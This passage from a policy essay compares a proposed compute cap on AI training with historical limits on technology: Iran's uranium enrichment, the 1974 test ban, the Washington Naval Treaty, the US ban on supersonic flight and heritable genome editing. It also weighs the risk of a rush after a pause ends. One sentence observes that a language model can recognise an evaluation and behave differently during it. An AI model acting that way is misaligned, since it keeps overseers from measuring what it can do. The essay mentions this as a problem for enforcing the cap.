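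Maas observes that governments found it easier to drop projects that had no profitable uses along the way, or that a single institution controlled. Companies sell AI at every stage of its development, and no single institution controls it. He does not claim that the record makes restraint on AI likely.

### How far these cases resemble giving up machine learning

For these cases, the answers to the four questions for weighing a precedent all suggest that forgoing machine learning would be much harder.

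None of these governments gave up every use of the technology it restricted. Germany closed its nuclear power stations but kept other uses of fission, and the Ottomans let Jews and Armenians print in their own scripts. Forgoing machine learning would mean giving up every use of it.

In every case, people who rejected a technology still had a tolerable substitute. An Ottoman judge could order a handwritten book instead of a printed one, and a German factory could run on electricity from coal instead of nuclear power. The best substitute for machine learning is a person for some tasks and software with hand-written rules for much of the rest. Programmers spent decades trying to make such software do tasks like recognising speech and translating, with much poorer results.

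Most of these limits could be enforced with few additional controls. Reactors are hard to hide, and maize grows in open fields. Coşgel and colleagues note that inspectors could enforce a rule about typefaces more easily than one about particular titles, because they would not have to read the books. But anyone with a laptop can fit a small model to data. A ban on machine learning would therefore require controls on personal computers from the first day, whereas a training cap might require them only after years of algorithmic progress.

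When a country rejected a technology, work on it usually continued elsewhere. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Ottoman readers could buy Arabic books printed in Italy, and China has built dozens of reactors while Germany was closing its own. Because others kept developing these technologies, the countries that refused them could still import the results or change their minds later. No country could do that if the whole world gave up machine learning. Geoengineering is the one large case in which practically every country has held back, and none of them had started using it.

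### What a missing precedent proves

No country has given up a general-purpose technology that its people already used widely, so a pause that amounted to forgoing machine learning would have no precedent. The nearest case is the Ottoman Empire, which was slow to adopt printing, possibly without ever banning it. The lack of precedent is good evidence that governments would find such a pause very hard to impose and even harder to maintain, especially since each would fear that rivals were cheating.

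The historical record does not prove that attempts to reject a whole technology would fail, because few governments have ever tried. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from past attempts, puts the probability of success at 1/(n + 2) after n failed attempts and no successes. If all 24 general-purpose technologies count as failed attempts, the chance is about 4 percent. But nobody tried to stop most of them. If governments made a serious attempt in only three cases, the chance is 20 percent. The formula is much too crude to forecast whether an AI treaty would succeed, but it illustrates how much the estimate depends on whether we count every technology or only those that governments seriously tried to stop.

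If a pause would only limit the performance of the most capable models, the lack of a precedent for giving up a whole technology is very weak evidence that the pause would fail. Suleyman's rule that technologies become cheaper and spread could hold for AI throughout such a pause, and supporters expect it to. Reactors can spread under limits on uranium enrichment, and genetic medicine can spread despite bans on heritable genome editing. A list of technologies that societies gave up would include neither restriction, so it can't show whether people obey such limits.

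## Historical cases of limiting performance while use went on

Governments have often let people keep using a technology while forbidding anyone to push it past a certain point. If a pause is a limit of this kind, it has many precedents. Five have clear rules and records long enough to compare with a training cap: three arms agreements, an aviation rule and a restriction on medicine.

### Uranium enrichment

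Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the roughly 5 percent that most power stations use or the roughly 93 percent that weapon designers prefer.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not limit how far uranium may be enriched, but Iran accepted a limit in its 2015 agreement with six powers, reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015). Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check its compliance.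 Iran could still run power stations, produce medical isotopes and buy more highly enriched fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 93 percent for a bomb comes before the 3.67 percent limit. The physicist Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a plant needs 232 kilograms of natural uranium for every kilogram at 93 percent. By the time the uranium reaches 5 percent, the plant has discarded most of the unwanted isotope and has only about 20 kilograms left to enrich. The table applies Holdren's assumptions to several grades.

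| Share of uranium-235 | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Separation work already done |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | 232 | 0% |
| 3.67% (Iran's limit) | 27.5 | 64% |
| 5% (most power stations) | 19.7 | 71% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 4.7 | 90% |
| 60% (Iran's highest grade so far) | 1.6 | 97% |

The agreement therefore limited quantities as well as the grade. Uranium makes up about two thirds of the gas by weight, so the 300 kilograms of gas allowed held about 200 kilograms of uranium. That was enough to produce about 7 kilograms enriched to 93 percent, and a compact bomb needs 20 to 25. For ten years Iran could also install no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at its main plant. By Holdren's figures, those machines would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

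The agreement also covered some research. For ten years Iran could test only four newer types of centrifuge with uranium, and it could not try other methods of enrichment. Its newest centrifuges do up to about ten times as much enrichment work as its oldest, so a limit on the number of machines would have restricted enrichment less each time engineers improved them. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on AI chips for a similar reason. Iranian physicists could still teach, publish and work on almost everything else.

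The limit held for about three and a half years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran enriched uranium beyond 3.67 percent the following year and reached 60 percent in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Holdren estimates that, with a little more enrichment, this would be enough for 11 to 14 weapons. The two countries attacked again in February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA could inspect only the Bushehr power station and did not know where the enriched uranium was.

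Since then the dispute has moved from how far Iran may enrich to whether it may enrich at all. United Nations resolutions require it to suspend all enrichment. On 17 June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that left the question to a final deal within 60 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. An American official had suggested that the deal would suspend enrichment for several years, according to the association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*. The 60 days ran out in August. The association's *Country Resources* reports that by November Iran was calling the American response to its latest proposal "inadequate".

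This arrangement closely resembles a training cap in structure. In both, people may use the technology below a numerical limit, inspectors check compliance, and permitted work shortens the route to forbidden work. Iran also gave up little civilian benefit, since its only power reactor ran on Russian fuel. But the case should worry supporters of a pause, because once the parties stopped trusting the limit, the stronger side began to demand that the weaker one stop the whole activity.

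### Underground nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had already given up tests in the air, in space and under water. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe it, and they carried out several hundred more tests in the meantime.

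The treaty limited the yield of nuclear tests but not of deployed weapons. The United States went on to deploy warheads that were too powerful to test at full yield under the treaty, including the B83 bomb of 1983, which had a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. In such a weapon, a small nuclear explosion sets off a much larger one. Designers could test the first stage at full strength and the second at reduced strength, then calculate how the complete weapon would behave.

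AI developers also test ideas on small models and predict how large ones will perform. But a training cap would restrict developers much more than the test limit restricted weapons laboratories, because a laboratory could build a large bomb without exploding it, while a developer can't get a large model without completing a large training run.

Each country judged the other's tests by their seismic waves, which depend on the rock as well as the bomb. Waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lose less energy on the way than waves from Nevada, so the same explosion registers about 0.4 magnitude units higher. An American analyst using the Nevada formula would have mistaken a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test for one of more than 400 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought its tests were within the limit.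 The two countries resolved much of the disagreement in 1988 by measuring explosions at each other's sites.

The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year of the 150-kiloton limit would not count as violations. This tolerance carried little risk because a 160-kiloton test is hardly more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one. Nobody knows whether a model slightly over a training cap would also be hardly more dangerous than one just under it.

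Civilians lost almost nothing from the limit, because power stations do not depend on weapon tests. The armed forces may not have lost much either. A more accurate missile can carry a smaller warhead, and both countries were already moving toward smaller warheads on more accurate missiles.

### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. The treaty limited smaller warships, such as cruisers, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number.

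All five navies were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth. The treaty had no provision for inspections, so other countries could not easily prove this. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage as well.

Countries also put effort into aircraft carriers. The treaty let them convert some unfinished ships they would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States and Japan each turned two large hulls into carriers. The negotiators had considered limiting aircraft too, but a committee concluded that this was impracticable, largely because nobody could separate military aviation from civil aviation. The treaty therefore didn't limit aircraft, the technology that would do most to make battleships obsolete.

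A training cap would likewise push effort into inference, better data and new methods, and one of these could matter more than the size of training runs. A government could respond by limiting more things, as the three naval powers did in 1930, but this would broaden the pause.

The treaty's structure was fairly similar to that of a training cap. It limited the size of each ship, let navies keep most of the technology, and did not restrict civilian shipbuilding. In 1934, for example, a Scottish yard launched the liner *Queen Mary*, which was longer than any battleship. The treaty was also much easier to enforce than a training cap would be, even without inspectors, because a battleship spends years in a dock where spies can see it.

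### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom, a sudden crack like thunder. After test flights in the 1960s and early 1970s caused a public backlash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1973 banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the country. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to replace the ban, the agency wanted to prevent the booms and limited speed only as a proxy, because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of noise and had limited means of monitoring or controlling it.

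Ordinary aviation kept growing. American airlines carried about 200 million passengers in 1973 and more than 900 million in 2019. Airliners still cruise at roughly 80 to 85 percent of the speed of sound, as they did in the 1960s, but they are far safer, and new ones burn much less fuel per passenger.

The ban may have prevented little of value, though the value of an industry that never existed is hard to measure. In the 1960s, 26 airlines reserved 122 of Boeing's planned supersonic airliners, but Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, two years before the ban. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, could legally fly at full speed over the Atlantic from 1976. Even so, only the two countries' national airlines operated it in regular service on their own account, and it burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary aircraft. High costs would therefore have kept most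 passengers on slower planes even without the ban. However, the ban closed the routes between the American coasts, where a cheaper successor might have found customers.

Even a successful successor would have added little to the economy. If 100 million American passengers a year each saved two hours, and valued an hour at $50, the gain before extra fuel costs would be $10 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of American output.

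The ban may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it. Under the proposed replacement, aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of the boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Pilots can meet this limit by choosing an altitude and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025, flying under a special research permit allowed by the 1973 rule.

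The ban was still in force in late August 2026, after the comment period on the proposal had closed (DLA Piper, 2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill with the same aim in March (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds US Senate Committee*, 2026), and a Senate committee has approved it too (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd’s Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act Clears Committee and Heads to Senate Floor*). Airlines would still need rules on noise at take-off and landing, and the deadline for final noise standards is June 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026).

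This case resembles a training cap in that it used an easily measured proxy and left the rest of the technology free to improve. It also offers a model for relaxing a limit, in which regulators first let researchers exceed it under permit and then replace the proxy with a measure of the harm itself. But that took more than fifty years, and supporters of a pause fear much worse from an experimental AI model than the rattled windows caused by an aircraft that breaks the speed limit.

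### Heritable genome editing

Gene editing can treat a patient's own cells, and those changes end with the patient. If scientists edit an embryo, the person who grows from it carries the change in every cell and may pass it on to children. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with rules on the subject prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it.

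In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made the implantation of edited embryos a specific crime. Through 2025 no other scientist had publicly reported such a birth. But that year several American start-ups said they would work towards editing embryos to prevent disease, so the restriction now faces commercial pressure.

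Meanwhile, treatments for patients advanced quickly. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits the blood stem cells of people with sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy they designed for his mutation. Neither treatment required editing an embryo. Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can also usually avoid it by having embryos tested, so editing would be the only option for fairly few of them.

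Human cloning has a similar history. Karpf went through the back issues of the magazine *Wired* and found writers between 1997 and 2002 insisting that cloning was inevitable because some rogue laboratory would do it. None did, and biomedical research moved towards gene editing and gene therapy. Karpf argues that the rogue laboratory was never realistic. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and a whole team of researchers would have had to deceive their university and risk their careers for an uncertain result.

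He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment shows the limits of this argument. He assembled a small team that used forged ethics documents, and the tools were cheap. A training run far above a cap is more like cloning, because it needs a large data centre and many people. It would become more like embryo editing as better methods made training cheaper.

This case is the loosest match to a training cap of the five, because the law restricts a use rather than a level of performance. It is more like a ban on using AI to build better AI. Many laboratories edit human cells and some edit embryos, so the restriction depends on how fertility clinics and researchers choose to use skills they already have. It failed once, and three children were born from edited embryos. People who expect superintelligence to be lethal could not treat a single failure of an AI restriction as calmly.

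### How much value lay above the limits

In all five cases, most of the value was available without exceeding the limit, but critics of a pause deny that this is true of AI. Power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, passengers mostly want cheap flights, and gene therapies treat people who are already alive. If critics are right that better AI would multiply economic growth, none of these limits meant giving up anything comparable.

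The weapons agreements had a further advantage, because a battleship is worth less if every rival has a bigger one. When five navies all stop at 35,000 tons, each saves money and keeps roughly the same relative strength. Some uses of AI are competitive in this way, such as cyberwarfare and perhaps advertising. But a better cancer drug works just as well when other countries have it too, so a country that went without it would lose the benefit even if every other country did the same.

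Governments also tend to agree to limits when they give up little by doing so. These five cases are therefore good evidence that governments can maintain such a limit while a technology stays in use, but weak evidence that they could maintain one that required them to give up a lot. The cases don't show how much a cap on AI would require them to give up. The airlines that queued for Boeing's supersonic airliner expected supersonic flight to be very valuable, but they found little value in it over the Atlantic, where it was allowed. Forecasts of AI's value could be too high in the same way, although AI already has far more users than Concorde ever did.

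### Comparing FLOP with other limits

A good limit has to be measurable and stay closely related to what the government wants to control. Uranium enrichment grade does well on both. Inspectors can measure it by analysing a sample, and the work needed to turn the uranium into bomb fuel depends only on the concentrations involved. Holdren explains that the amount of work follows from thermodynamics, whatever machine does the separating. Better centrifuges only do the work faster.

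MIRI's cap on training compute starts with a wider margin than Iran's limit on uranium enrichment. A run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only 0.1 percent of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, whereas uranium at Iran's limit has already had 64 percent of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade. But algorithmic progress shrinks the compute margin every year, while the work needed to enrich uranium to a given level stays fixed.

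Tonnage also became a worse guide to fighting power, but slowly. The British battleship *Nelson*, completed in 1927, had nine 16-inch guns and a speed of 23 knots. The American *North Carolina*, completed in 1941 and designed to the same 35,000-ton limit, had the same number and calibre of guns but could make about 28 knots. It also had better armour, radar and anti-aircraft guns. By comparison, if training efficiency tripled every year for fourteen years, a developer could do nearly five million times as much with a fixed amount of compute.

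An inspector with access to a data centre could probably estimate the compute used in a training run more accurately than seismologists in the 1980s could estimate the yield of a distant explosion.

The speed limit on aircraft prevented sonic booms, because no aircraft can produce one below it, but it became too strict once pilots could fly faster without a boom reaching the ground, since it then prohibited harmless flights. A fixed FLOP limit could be too strict and too loose at the same time, prohibiting a large model that only predicts the weather while permitting a smaller one that does AI research.

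The FAA plans to fix its proxy by measuring pressure on the ground. The equivalent for AI would be to test what a model can do and limit that. Unlike an aircraft, however, a language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. Users also often discover abilities that the developer's tests missed.

### Restrictions on research

Governments maintained most of these limits without controlling research in general. Enforcing speed limits didn't require restricting aerodynamics research, and the naval treaty let engineers design any ship, provided nobody built the prohibited ones. Countries do limit some research on human embryos, but gene editing as a field has grown under those rules.

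Uranium enrichment is the partial exception. Governments have kept centrifuge designs secret for decades and restricted exports of parts, in addition to the controls on Iran's centrifuge research. Even so, the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These controls covered a small specialty that few people outside the nuclear industry needed. General AI training methods have far more users, so similar controls on them would affect far more legitimate work.

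A training cap lasting only a few years might not need such controls and would resemble these precedents fairly well. None of the five cases is a model for a cap that lasts decades and has to restrict general methods.

### When a limit ends

Some people who worry about AI fear that a pause could end in a sudden rush, with developers making up the lost ground if chips had kept improving while training runs stood still. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this effect, known as overhang, in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good examples. A clear example would need an outside event that stopped progress, inputs that kept improving in the meantime, and a burst of growth that returned the technology to its earlier trend.

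The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and the record did not rise much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. When someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people had spent much money on breaking the record. If more had been at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

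AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is uncommon. Governments rarely remove a restriction completely. After Asilomar, for example, strict guidelines replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and the FAA proposes to replace its speed limit with a noise limit. Investors and students also leave a field when the law stops it, and the students take longer to come back. A paused industry also buys fewer inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly.

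This evidence is weaker than it may seem from several hundred graphs, because very few of the technologies had gone through an outside pause. The point about inputs also applies poorly to a training cap, because companies could still run models, so they would keep buying chips and chip makers would keep improving them.

The size of any overhang would depend on what else the pause restricted. If a cap lasted five years, and each year chips delivered 40 percent more computing per dollar and algorithms became three times as efficient, the same money would buy about 1,300 times as much effective training at the end as at the start. If a treaty also stopped chip progress and slowed algorithmic progress to 12 percent a year, it would buy 1.8 times as much. The narrowest pause would do the least damage to machine learning but allow the fastest scaling afterwards.

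Two of the limits described above ended in what looks more like overhang. The naval treaties expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Before the treaties it had planned ships of only 47,500 tons. The United States completed ten battleships between 1941 and 1944 and built more than a hundred aircraft carriers during the war, most of them small. But navies were arming for war and would have built quickly in any case.

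Iran went from 3.67 to 60 percent enrichment in less than two years, helped by newer centrifuges that the agreement had let it test. It had also already reached 20 percent years before the agreement. Both limits ended in a confrontation, which gave governments strong reasons to hurry. An AI pause that ended because one country withdrew might therefore produce a faster rush than one that governments agreed to lift.

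Overhang would be dangerous if it gave safety researchers less time to study each new model, but it would also let people get the benefits delayed by a pause sooner. AI Impacts expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. A five-year pause would then leave people about five years behind where they would otherwise have been, for as long as progress continued. Supporters of a pause who cite this study to dismiss the danger of a rush cannot also assume that the world would quickly catch up.

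The table sets the five limits side by side.

| Case | Quantity limited | Value above the limit | Other restrictions needed | Where effort went | Match to a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment in Iran | Grade, stockpile and number of centrifuges | Small for civilian uses | Inspections and limits on centrifuge research | Permitted centrifuge tests, then higher grades after the agreement failed | Close in structure, but physics fixes the work needed |
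| Underground nuclear tests | Yield of each test | Small, and only military | Seismic monitoring | Smaller tests, calculation and accuracy | Partial, because designers could build weapons larger than they could test |
| Warships | Tonnage and gun size | Mostly relative to rivals | Few, and no inspections | Cruisers, carriers and aircraft | Fairly close in form, but violations were easier to see |
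| Supersonic flight over the US | Speed, as a proxy for noise | Probably small, though hard to measure | Almost none | Cheaper, safer and more efficient airliners | Partial, with far lower stakes if someone broke the rule |
| Heritable genome editing | Use of edited embryos in pregnancy | Small so far, since most couples have alternatives | Rules for clinics and some embryo research | Gene therapy for patients | Loose, because the law restricts a use |
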